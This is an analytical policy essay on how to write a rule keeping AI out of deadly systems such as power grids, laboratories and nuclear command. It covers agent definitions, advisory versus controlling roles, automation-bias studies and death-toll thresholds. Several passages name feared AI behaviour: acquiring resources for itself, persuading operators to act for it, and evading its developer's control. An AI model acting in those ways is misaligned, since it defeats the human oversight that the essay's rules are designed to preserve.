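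In May 2026, three Chinese agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, which Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) describes as promoting both standardised use and innovation. Sinocism's translation defines agents as "intelligent systems with autonomous capabilities for perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". If a system needs all five capabilities to qualify, a developer might escape the definition by giving an agent no memory. Energy is among the 19 areas in which the guidelines prioritise the use of agents, according to the University of Hong Kong's summary, *智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见* (2026), so China is not trying to keep agents out of sensitive sectors.

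### One model in four deployments

Most of these definitions describe a working system rather than the model inside it. IMDA distinguishes an agent's "action-space" from its autonomy, both of which an organisation can adjust. The action-space is what the agent can reach and change, and depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy depends on its instructions and on how much people are involved. Memory and running time matter too, because a system that keeps notes and runs for days can pursue plans that wouldn't fit in a single exchange.

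Suppose a laboratory uses one language model in four ways, without altering the model.

1. *Chatbot.* A technician asks for a protocol, reads the answer and decides whether to carry it out.
2. *Chatbot with a script.* A colleague writes a short program that sends each answer straight to a pipetting robot. The model still answers one question at a time, chooses no tools and receives no results.
3. *Agent with a lab account.* The laboratory adds a login, a budget and a file for notes. A researcher sets a goal on Friday, and until Monday the system orders experiments, reads the results and picks the next ones.
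4. *One of many agents.* A supervising agent divides the project among copies of the model. One copy designs experiments, another checks the doses, and a third places the orders.

The table applies the definitions to each deployment. For the fourth, it gives the answer for the whole group, then the answer for the copy that checks doses if that differs.

| Definition | 1. Chatbot | 2. With a script | 3. Lab account | 4. One of many |
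|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Low agency | Higher, because its impact is direct | High on all four characteristics | High; the dose checker low |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Efficacy 2 | Efficacy 3 | Efficacy 3 or more, with higher autonomy and goal complexity | As for 3; the dose checker lower |
| Feng and colleagues | Level 1 | Arguably still Level 1 | Level 4 or 5, depending on approvals | Level 4 or 5; the dose checker perhaps Level 1 |
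| Staufer and colleagues, agency tests | No | No | Yes | Yes; the dose checker no |
| E-SIGN Act wording | Arguable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| California, July version | No, exempt | No, because it sets itself no tasks | Yes | Yes; the dose checker arguable |
| OECD, "AI agent" | No | Arguable | Yes | Yes; the dose checker arguable |
| OECD, "agentic AI" | No | No | No, because it works alone | Yes |
| IMDA, common features | No | No, because it takes a single step | Yes | Yes; the dose checker arguable |
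| Chinese guidelines | No | Arguable | Yes | Yes; the dose checker arguable |

The third deployment is the first that most of the modern definitions clearly count as agentic. But the model's text already moves real liquids in the second, without anyone reading it. If the model writes a dose a thousand times too high, the technician with the chatbot may catch it, while the script passes it on. Only the two graded research profiles and the American wording from 2000 clearly distinguish the second deployment from the first. A drafter who worries mainly about a wrong output reaching a machine should look at directness, which the word "agentic" describes poorly.

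In the fourth deployment, the copy that checks doses only receives and returns text, much like the chatbot. Feng and colleagues allow an agent's user to be another AI system, so the copy could count as Level 1 with a machine as its operator. A rule permitting "Level 1 only" would have to require a human user and apply to the group as well as to each member. Dividing the work is safer in one respect, because each agent can have narrower permissions, but IMDA warns that groups can behave in ways that tests of the individual agents would not predict.

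Even one deployment may operate at several levels of autonomy. IMDA describes an agent that handles computer-support requests at Dayos, an automation company. It resolves about 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30 per cent, it proposes a repair and waits for an engineer's approval. It doesn't act on the remaining 10 per cent, which includes security changes. Any one autonomy level assigned to the whole product would be wrong for at least 40 per cent of requests.

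### Classifiers, thermostats and permission settings

Critics of a rule limited to agents can point to a missile-warning classifier. It makes no plans and uses no tools, but it could still contribute to a nuclear war by reporting launches that never happened. Because it only observes, it has an efficacy of zero on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale.

A defender of a ban that covers only agents can argue that classifiers and agents call for different precautions. A classifier chooses from a short list of labels, so engineers can measure how often it is wrong and a crew can compare its output with radar, although nobody has recordings of a real nuclear attack to test it on. An agent can combine permitted actions in ways that nobody listed, so testing covers much less of what it might do. These differences are a good reason to write separate rules, but they don't imply that a ban on agents would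 make nuclear command safe.

A definition of an agentic system could also be too broad. A thermostat senses, acts and has a goal, as does the governor that holds a turbine at a steady speed, and a ban that covered every such device would shut down the grid. Chan and colleagues offer a partial answer by treating many factory robots as highly autonomous but not agentic, because the robots work within a factory and affect only the intended product. That reasoning applies poorly to a power grid, where one device's action can disturb equipment far away.

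Underspecification is a better test here. Engineers decided in advance how the governor responds to each measurement, so it has no latitude in how it reaches its goal. It would count a controller that learned by trial and error to keep voltage steady as considerably more agentic, even if that controller did the same job. That seems the right result for a safety rule, but a drafter who switched from "AI" to "agentic" to avoid arguing about learned software will have to argue about it anyway.

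Permission settings are the most practical difficulty. An administrator can turn a chatbot into an agent with a lab account in an afternoon, so a legal system may become illegal with no change to the model. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel ask at what point one agent becomes a different agent, and suggest reappraising each deployment regularly. Feng and colleagues propose a firmer measure, in which an outside body certifies the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment, and a change to any of them could invalidate it until the developer renewed it.

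A regulator could also judge a system by the most capable version that its operator could easily set up. Staufer and colleagues used this method to assess platforms on which customers build their own agents. In settings where failures could kill people, it would stop an operator from calling a system a chatbot just because its tools were switched off during an inspection. It would also ban some harmless chatbots whose tools nobody intended to use.

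The burden is lighter if the rule depends on settings that are hard to change. IMDA advises organisations to enforce human approval through system-level controls where possible, because a model may "forget" an instruction in its prompt or someone may bypass the instruction. A laboratory could likewise refuse to give any AI system a login for ordering experiments, and a change to that policy would leave a record. The script in the second deployment would get past this control because it sends the model's text to the robot through the colleague's login.

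## Where advising ends and controlling begins

A laboratory that refuses its AI system a login stops it from placing orders but still has AI in the building. Most proposed exclusion rules similarly forbid one role and let AI do other work nearby. In the specimen rule, the forbidden role is "control".

### Five roles, from data to action

Suppose a power line is close to overheating. Software in the grid's control room could have any of five roles, in rising order of influence:

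1. *Supplying data.* The software collects measurements from the line, discards readings that look faulty and displays the rest.
2. *Forecasting.* It predicts that the line will overheat in twenty minutes.
3. *Recommending.* It proposes disconnecting the line, and nothing happens until an operator agrees.
4. *Acting unless vetoed.* It shows a warning that it will disconnect the line in sixty seconds, then does so unless an operator cancels.
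5. *Acting alone.* It disconnects the line, and the operator finds out afterwards.

The clearest boundary is between software that recommends an action and software that acts unless someone vetoes it. If the operator has fallen asleep, a recommendation to disconnect a power line has no effect, but software that acts unless vetoed will disconnect the line when its countdown ends. An engineer can usually tell the two apart by checking whether a command can reach the equipment without any input from a person.

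A rule against AI systems that act without human approval would forbid protective relays and launch-authority software, since both act alone. It would also forbid language models that order experiments, unless a researcher approved each order. Demand forecasts, missile-warning classifiers and chatbots used for memos would stay legal.

Software that the rule allows can still do great harm. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, in which people act on bad advice, from errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. A filter that discards the one reading that mattered can cause an error of omission without recommending anything. Inaction is not always safe either, because an overheating power line may fail while the software waits for a person to answer.

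### The red line from the Athens Roundtable

The Athens Roundtable's red line on infrastructure draws almost exactly this distinction between advising and controlling. As The Future Society recorded it, advanced AI models should have no "direct access to or executive control over" critical infrastructure. They could recommend actions but "never execute them without human intervention". The red line also covers large financial services and the computers that host the models, because participants feared that an AI might acquire resources for itself.

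Two phrases in the proposed rule need clearer definitions. "Human intervention" could mean that a person approves each action, that a person has a chance to veto it, or that a person once decided to switch the software on. "Direct access" could cover reading data as well as sending commands. A model needs measurements from the grid to give sensible advice about disconnecting a line, so if reading data counts as access, the rule would prevent the advice it is meant to allow. The participants presumably meant the ability to send commands.

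Requiring an operator's approval offers some protection against jailbreaks, since an attacker who took over the model would still have to get a harmful recommendation past the operator. But participants in a separate discussion about losing control of AI warned that capable models might persuade people to take actions the models could not take themselves.

The participants also worried that people would rubber-stamp the output of military systems, approving it without meaningful review. They thought governments and AI companies would cite national security and claim that superficial oversight was enough. The Future Society does not list rubber-stamping among the problems with the infrastructure red line, but the concern applies equally to a grid operator who clicks "approve" two hundred times a shift.

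### In the loop, on the loop, and meaningful control

Military specialists say a human is *in the loop* when the machine waits for a person's decision, as it does when it only recommends. The human is *on the loop* when the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it.

DefenseScoop (2023) quotes two Pentagon categories that roughly match. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further input, but operators can override it. The semi-autonomous category includes some "fire and forget" missiles, which home in on the target on their own after launch. A person can therefore be in the loop for one decision and have no influence over what follows.

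*Meaningful human control* is a more demanding idea, common in debates about autonomous weapons. It requires that the person's involvement affect the outcome, but people disagree about what that takes. At the London meeting, the red line on autonomous weapons called for explicit human confirmation before any lethal attack, a strict version of the human in the loop. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has urged the United States and China to agree on a shared definition, to stop them from using identical language to justify different levels of machine autonomy, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

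### From "appropriate levels" to a list of requirements

The United States uses a looser phrase. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase dates from the directive's first version in 2012. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, calls it a centrepiece of the American position in UN talks on autonomous weapons.

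The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. Kelley Sayler, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service quoted in *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), reads it as requiring human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A commander could study the area and decide to deploy a weapon, which would then operate autonomously. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for missing the chance to clear up ambiguities in the wording.

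The directive also requires that operators receive clear feedback on a system's status and have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. A weapon that cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or request further input. The directive covers only weapons, so a missile-warning classifier would probably fall outside it.

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that keeps the old phrase and adds to it. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), which also reports a flat ban on using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, the systems covered by the bill would have to:

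- allow human operators to supervise them
- include a way to intervene or to terminate their operation
- include fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
- give their controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets

An inspector can check a weapon for a stop mechanism or a log, but not for "appropriate" judgment. The committee's requirements still depend heavily on words such as "adequate" and on any exceptions. The committee took substantial parts of its text from U.S. Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026). Kelly's bill imposes a similar list of requirements only "to the maximum extent practicable", and requires supervision, intervention and manual fallback only "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer could argue that supervision is not appropriate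 for a weapon designed to act very fast.

The committee's list is more concrete than the Athens red line but more permissive. A weapon that selects and attacks targets could meet all five requirements if an operator watches it and has a working stop button. The table compares the wordings on the three most influential roles.

| Wording | Recommending | Acting unless vetoed | Acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
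| Athens red line | Allowed | Probably forbidden, unless a chance to veto counts as "human intervention" | Forbidden |
| Human in the loop | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Human on the loop | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Directive 3000.09 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed in principle, usually after senior officials approve the weapon |
| Senate committee's draft | Allowed | Allowed | Probably forbidden if nobody can supervise or stop the system |

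The wording of the American rules may change. Basumallik and colleagues report that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. A vote to begin debate on the Senate bill failed on 14 July. According to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, the Democratic leader objected to military action in Iran and the bill's overall cost, not its rules on AI.

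### How much a reviewer is worth

Suppose a machine's advice is wrong at a rate *e*, and the person who reviews it catches a share *c* of the errors. The rate of harmful actions is then

$$e(1-c)$$

As an illustration, if 1% of recommendations are wrong and the reviewer catches 90% of those errors, 0.1% of recommendations lead to harmful actions, or 10 in every 10,000. If the reviewer catches only 10%, the rate is 0.9%, or 90 in 10,000. With no reviewer, it would be 100 in 10,000. Both reviewers sign the same form, so the signature doesn't show how much harm the review prevents.

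Better software may not solve the problem, because *c* may fall as *e* falls. A reviewer who has seen a thousand good recommendations in a row has little reason to study the next one. Suppose the developers reduce the error rate from 1% to 0.2%, and the reviewer goes from catching 90% of errors to catching 10%. Harmful actions rise from 10 to 18 per 10,000 recommendations, although the software makes one-fifth as many errors.

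Reviewers can also reject good advice, which the simple formula leaves out. If they wrongly refuse a share *r* of correct recommendations, and a wrongful refusal does as much harm as a wrongful action, the total becomes

$$e(1-c) + (1-e)r$$

With *e* at 1%, *c* at 90% and *r* at 1%, the total is about 109 in 10,000, slightly worse than having no reviewer. Wrongful refusals matter less where a refusal only causes a delay, as it would for most laboratory experiments.

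People have died both when operators relied on automated systems and when they overrode them. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which American Patriot air-defence systems contributed to three deaths. Automated tracking and identification failed, and established practice was to leave the systems on their automatic settings. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output.

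### What the experiments found

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Horowitz and Kahn studied it in 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants compared features such as the shape of an aircraft's tail with a guide to decide whether the aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they attempted ten more in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to decide.

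In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had been extensively tested or was still being tested, and whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. People who got every practice round wrong went on to change their answers over 25% of the time when an AI advised them, compared with 18% for people with perfect practice scores.

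These figures measure willingness to follow advice, which differs from automation bias because some of the changes corrected a mistake. They suggest that a short introduction to AI could make operators more trusting rather than more careful, although the experiment compared different people and did not train anyone.

Kahn and colleagues came closer to measuring bad oversight. In May 2025, they gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked only at AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

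Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and the public did so in 9.0%. Those percentages include rounds where the advice was right. In rounds where it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. The 95% confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1% and 15.0 to 21.3%, do not overlap.

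The result gives some hope that training helps, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show what caused the difference. The cadets had also chosen a military career and volunteered for the survey, and they took it three years after the public did.

Kahn and colleagues also found that cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they believed the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of the time against 4.6%). In the experiment, the "tested" adviser was no more likely to be right, so the label made cadets more willing to follow bad advice as well as good. Kahn and colleagues regard the greater willingness to follow a tested adviser as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and in working life it might be.

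The 8.3% figure covers only people who changed their answers to match bad advice, not those who had already made the same mistake by themselves, so it should not be used as the share of errors that a trained operator lets through. The experiment also did not test errors of omission. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, which many real operators do not do, and the advice was wrong often enough to keep them alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when a machine was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator whose software is wrong once in a hundred times may therefore do considerably worse than the cadets.

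### Whether a human signature is enough

A simple approval rule is easy to write into law. Under it, nothing happens while the operator is away, an investigator knows whom to question after an accident, and a conscientious operator has the chance to stop a disaster. But a signature does not show that the operator used that chance, and the arithmetic suggests that requiring only a signature could leave the danger almost unchanged.

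Supporters of human control reply that human review can be meaningful if the reviewer has enough time, independent information and the authority to refuse. The evidence is strongest for independent information. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the most effective designs encourage people to question a machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations from the machine are a poor substitute, because overly simple or very demanding ones can increase misplaced trust. In the hardest rounds of their own experiment, the image completely hid one of the three identifying features, and the researchers left these rounds out of their measure of bias because no participant could have checked the advice. A grid operator who sees only the software's summary is in much the same position. The Senate committee's draft would require "adequate monitoring data", but that data could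 come entirely from the system being supervised.

The time a person needs to check a recommendation depends on the task. Ten seconds may be enough to compare a wing with a drawing, but not to find out whether a sensor has failed. A rule could set a minimum review time for each type of decision, or limit how many recommendations one person may approve in an hour.

An operator's authority to refuse a system's advice depends more on the employer than on the machine. Kahn and colleagues point out that when standing procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, bad results can follow even if no individual is biased. The same would happen at a grid company that disciplined operators for delays but never for careless approvals. Senator Kelly's bill would help by letting operators report concerns about a system without fear of reprisal. It would also require the military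 to test regularly whether operators can still identify targets manually, since those who have lost that skill have little basis for disagreeing with the software.

A regulator could measure the quality of review directly by slipping known errors in among the recommendations and counting how many the operators catch. This would give an estimate of *c*, which a signature can't provide. The tests would have to resemble real failures, though, and operators who expected them might be more careful while the tests lasted.

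All of this takes time the software was supposed to save. Kahn and colleagues report that an American army corps using the Maven targeting system performed about as well with only twenty people as a targeting cell with more than 2,000 support staff did in the Iraq war. If those twenty had to check every target against independent evidence, the corps would need many more people or more time to choose its targets.

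## How deadly a system must be before the rule applies

Nobody would pay for careful human review of a parking meter's software, so a drafter has to decide which systems are dangerous enough for the rule to cover. The specimen rule offers only the phrase "a deadly threat", which could become a number in at least three ways:

- *Deaths possible.* The rule covers a system if its worst credible accident would kill at least, say, 50 people.
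- *Deaths expected.* The rule covers a system if its average yearly toll exceeds a limit. To find the average, an engineer multiplies the toll of each possible accident by its yearly probability and adds up the results.
- *Probability of a given toll.* The rule covers a system if the yearly chance of an accident that kills 50 or more exceeds a limit.

Safety engineers relate the three with a curve. Let *F(n)* be the number of accidents per year, on average, that kill *n* people or more. The possible toll is the point where the curve ends, and the probability test looks at its height at one value of *n*. The expected toll is the sum of all the heights:

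$$E = \sum_{n \ge 1} F(n)$$

An accident that kills three people adds to *F*(1), *F*(2) and *F*(3), so the sum counts it three times, once for each death.

### Fifty people in American state law

Some AI statutes already contain a death toll. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, defines "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

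- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

New York's RAISE Act originally dealt with "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of 100 or more people or at least $1 billion of damage, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate, replaced that term with California's "catastrophic risk" and its threshold of more than fifty people. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes other changes that copy California, so New York probably lowered the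 figure more for consistency between states than because of new evidence about danger. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois has adopted a nearly identical definition and that its law, like New York's, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

All three laws govern developers rather than the places where people use AI. In California, a developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish how it manages catastrophic risk, and every frontier developer must report serious incidents. The law places no duties on a grid company that buys a model from one of these developers, and it doesn't stop the company from connecting the model to a substation.

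An exclusion rule could not borrow the definition of "catastrophic risk" unchanged. Suppose a frontier model that runs a substation misreads a sensor and blacks out a city, and sixty people die. The model has not helped with a weapon or evaded anyone's control, and an unintended error is probably neither a cyberattack nor murder. The deaths would fall outside the definition, although such accidents make people want AI kept off the grid. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which would exempt American nuclear command.

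A rule could reuse this number of victims, but it would also have to define how likely the harm must be. The three states set an exact number of victims but describe the probability only as "foreseeable" and "material". A lawyer could argue either way about whether a one-in-a-million chance of a massacre is material. The count also includes serious injuries, so a laboratory accident that put 51 people in hospital and killed none would meet the threshold.

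### Canvey Island and the Seveso tonnages

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), classes the risk of an accident that kills 50 people or more as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year.

The figure comes from Canvey Island, on the Thames, where experts studied the industrial installations and estimated the danger to people living nearby. Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers judged the risk, after some improvements, to be just tolerable. The criterion therefore reflects what one government was once willing to accept. HSE calls its criteria guidelines rather than rigid benchmarks, and warns that they may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. A missile-warning system surely differs from a chemical works at least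 as much as a stadium does.

When a risk is intolerable, the operator can try to reduce it before any ban. HSE considers a ban on one of two grounds. The first is that the danger is so hard to control that nobody could trust any precaution, as with 2-naphthylamine, a chemical that causes cancer. The second is that the precautions satisfy experts but do not reassure society. Bans on either ground are rare. People who want AI kept out of deadly systems because nobody can inspect a neural network are relying on the first ground. The second would require only that the public, through its elected institutions, remain unconvinced by the precautions.

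The European Union's Seveso III directive, which takes its name from an Italian town that a chemical release contaminated in 1976, does without probabilities when it decides which sites to cover. It lists dangerous substances and gives two quantities for each. A site that holds the smaller quantity has to meet basic safety duties, and a site that holds the larger one has to meet stricter duties. The quantities are 10 and 25 tonnes for chlorine, 0.3 and 0.75 tonnes for the poison gas phosgene, and 2,500 and 25,000 tonnes for petrol and similar fuels. A site with several substances of a similar kind divides the quantity *q* of each by its limit *Q* and adds up the fractions. The directive applies if

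$$\frac{q_1}{Q_1} + \frac{q_2}{Q_2} + \dots \ge 1$$

For example, a plant with 6 tonnes of chlorine and 0.15 tonnes of phosgene is below the lower limit for each. But 6/10 + 0.15/0.3 = 1.1, which is more than 1, so the plant must meet the basic duties.

An inspector can check a tonnage from the delivery records, without estimating how often tanks burst. The drawback is that the limits ignore the surroundings. Twenty-five tonnes of chlorine count the same beside a housing estate as on an empty moor, although the site's safety planning may then have to account for the neighbours.

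### Two systems, three tests

A hypothetical System A has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing ten million people, which is ten expected deaths a year. A hypothetical System B has a one-in-a-hundred chance each year of killing 200, which is two.

| Test | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths possible | Covered: 10 million possible | Covered: 200 possible |
| More than 5 expected deaths a year | Covered: 10 a year | Exempt: 2 a year |
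| 50 or more deaths likelier than 1 in 5,000 a year | Exempt: 1 in 1,000,000 | Covered: 1 in 100 |

The test of possible deaths covers both systems, but it would also cover ferries, football grounds and waterworks, because it leaves out the probability of an accident. The probability test doesn't cover System A, because it gives 50 deaths and ten million deaths the same weight.

HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, instructions for inspectors of chemical sites that the regulator has since withdrawn, suggests a way to repair the probability test. It treats the Canvey figure as one point on a line along which the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the toll:

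$$F(n) = \frac{0.01}{n}$$

This line sets the limit at one in 5,000 a year for 50 deaths and one in 50,000 for 500 deaths. For System B, at 200 deaths, the limit is one in 20,000, and the system's risk is 200 times that. For System A, at ten million deaths, the limit is one in a billion, and the system's risk is a thousand times that. The line therefore covers both systems and ranks A as the worse. But it is based on a judgement about the neighbours of an industrial site, and no minister ever agreed to extend that judgement to a toll 200,000 times larger.

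A test based on the risk to each person would reverse the ranking. If System A threatens the same ten million people all year, each has a one-in-a-million yearly chance of dying from it, which HSE treats as the upper limit of "broadly acceptable" risk. If the 200 people near System B are always the same ones, each has a one-in-a-hundred chance, a hundred times HSE's limit for members of the public. HSE accepts that low risks to individuals can add up to a total that society will not tolerate, so it has a separate criterion for large accidents.

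Specialists also disagree about whether one big accident is worse than many small ones with the same total toll. Expected deaths are the preferred measure in the withdrawn HSE guidance, because researchers had questioned giving extra weight to large accidents. Someone who fears nuclear war may think the extra weight is essential, since a country can recover from a hundred small disasters but perhaps never from the sudden loss of ten million people.

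### Probabilities without a record

System A's one-in-a-million chance is assumed for the example, but someone would have to estimate the chance for a real system. Chemical regulators can at least count past accidents. The European Commission (2025) reports an average of just under 22 major industrial accidents a year in the EU from 2019 to 2022. No comparable record exists for learned software in charge of deadly equipment.

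Waiting for a record would take a very long time. If the yearly chance of an accident is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* years is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

If a system has a chance *p* of causing an accident each year, the chance of seeing no accident in *n* years falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. To show with 95% confidence that the yearly chance is below one in 5,000, a regulator would need about 15,000 years of operation without an accident, or 150 years at each of a hundred identical sites. Showing that it is below one in a million would take three million accident-free years. A software update that changes how the system behaves would restart the count.

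Engineers usually estimate the chance of a rare accident by splitting it into steps, so they don't have to wait for accidents to happen. If a sensor, its backup and the operator each fail one time in a hundred, and they fail independently, all three fail together one time in a million. But if a single software fault disables both the sensor and the backup, the real figure could be close to one in 10,000. Even for chemical plants, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) warned inspectors of "considerable uncertainties" in the inputs and told them to treat the results as indications.

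Errors of this size would change which systems the rule covers. If the true chance for System A were one in ten million, its expected toll would be one death a year instead of ten, and the expected-deaths test would exempt it. The operator, who may well commission the estimate, would benefit from the lower figure. The possible-deaths test avoids most of the dispute over probabilities, which is a good argument for it despite its breadth, but people would still disagree about which accidents are credible.

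### Indirect deaths, and deaths without the AI

Counting deaths is difficult even after an accident. In a winter power cut, some people may die within minutes because a ventilator stops, and others weeks later because a cold house worsened an illness. A drafter has to decide how long after the event a death still counts and how directly the system must have caused it. California's phrase "materially contribute" is fairly broad. A test that required direct cause would exempt a missile-warning classifier, since a crew, a leader and a launch officer would all have to act before anyone died.

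The count may also need to include deaths that the system prevents. HSE points out that electricity kills some people every year and saves many more, for instance by running life-support machines. The software that controls a system can also save more people than it kills. Suppose a learned controller would halve System B's yearly chance of disaster, from one in 100 to one in 200. Keeping AI out would then mean one more expected death a year. The specimen rule would still forbid the controller, because it applies based on how deadly the system is, regardless of whether AI makes it more or less so.

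Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, reject average human performance as a benchmark for AI in defence. They argue that AI fails in ways that are hard to predict and different from human failures, so regulators should hold it to the limits that already apply to other safety-critical machinery. This is a fair warning about System B's controller, because a lower average failure rate might hide a new kind of accident. It is a weaker reason to reject the comparison altogether, because people will want to know which option has killed fewer patients if a hospital's electricity depends on the choice.

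### Small devices that are deadly together

An electric car charger draws about 7 kilowatts, and no rule about mass death would cover a single charger. A million chargers draw 7 gigawatts, roughly the output of seven large nuclear reactors. If they all switched on at once, the sudden demand could bring down a grid.

The danger depends on whether the chargers fail together. If one in 10,000 of the million chargers is faulty at any time and the faults are unrelated, about a hundred malfunction at once and nobody notices. If they all run the same software, one bad update can affect every charger. Testing a single charger would not reveal the difference.

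The older safety rules add up dangers only within a boundary. Seveso adds up the substances at one establishment. HSE assesses a "single major industrial activity" as a whole, and its examples are one company's units on one site, a pipeline, and a railway line that carries dangerous goods. Neither boundary would take in chargers spread across a million garages. The American statutes do a little better because they count the victims of a "single incident" wherever the equipment is, but they don't help an engineer determine beforehand whether a charger is a deadly system.

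A drafter could instead add up every device that one command or update can reach. This would cover the chargers, but it would also cover most smartphones, whose makers can update hundreds of millions at a time, so the drafter would also have to consider what the devices can switch on or off. A manufacturer might then evade the rule by dividing its chargers among several update services, each just under the limit. This would still do some good, because one bad command could no longer reach every charger.

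### Banning the outcome or its precursors

Some lawyers would drop death tolls as the legal test. Katalina Hernández's *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* (2025) criticises proposed bans that define artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that matches people at most intellectual work, as whatever could lead to human extinction. Hernández argues that a ban defined by its outcome cannot take effect until the harm has happened, and that after an extinction nobody would be left to enforce it. The paper says the law should instead prohibit measurable precursors, the conditions that make the disaster possible, and hold developers liable whatever they intended. Otherwise, Hernández argues, companies will treat fines as a cost of doing business and stay just inside the wording, much as multinationals do with tax.

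Hernández models the threshold on three from arms control: 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. These are less like bans than the essay suggests, since the International Atomic Energy Agency uses the first two to plan its inspections and the third comes from an export-control arrangement between governments. They do show that officials can agree on a measurable quantity well before anyone builds a bomb.

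The objection applies less strongly to the specimen rule, which concerns a "threat" and so can apply before anyone dies. But before an accident, a prosecutor would have to persuade a court that the threat existed, and the defence would call an expert who estimated a lower probability of harm. The trial would be shorter if the rule were based on a precursor to the harm. For the grid, the rule might forbid learned software from having a live command path to more than a fixed number of megawatts. For laboratories, it might depend on which microbes they store.

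Readers of the essay replied that limits on precursors can fail to prevent the harm they target. Hernández had defended the American ban on assault weapons as legally clear because it listed models and features such as magazines of more than ten rounds. One reader answered that the ban left more powerful hunting rifles legal and did little to reduce deaths, its real aim. The same reader gave another example of better algorithms undercutting a limit on training compute. About four months after OpenAI previewed its first "reasoning" model, university researchers could add a similar ability to an existing model for under $5,000.

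California's SB 53 orders a state department to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer", which depend on training compute, according to the text in AGORA. The law requires no such review of the 50-person figure. Legislators evidently expect the compute-based definitions to go out of date, which may happen within a year or two, while a death-toll threshold can stay the same for decades.

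The rule could include a catch-all clause that also forbids any dangerous method nobody has thought of yet. Hernández doubts this would work, because a company's lawyers will start from the written text and look for a way round it. The Seveso directive compromises by naming 48 substances or groups of substances and adding general categories such as "acute toxic" and "explosives", so it covers a newly invented poison as soon as a laboratory measures how poisonous it is. Megawatts might serve as a similar measure for grid software. There is no comparable measure for a missile-warning classifier, because its danger depends on what people do with its labels.

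### Who decides what is tolerable

Somebody still has to choose the numbers. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have taken over a decision that belongs to the public. They rely on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. In Starr's view, technologists in a democracy should estimate a risk and leave others to decide whether to accept it. Canvey Island roughly followed that pattern. Experts produced the figures, and ministers accepted the risk after a debate in Parliament.

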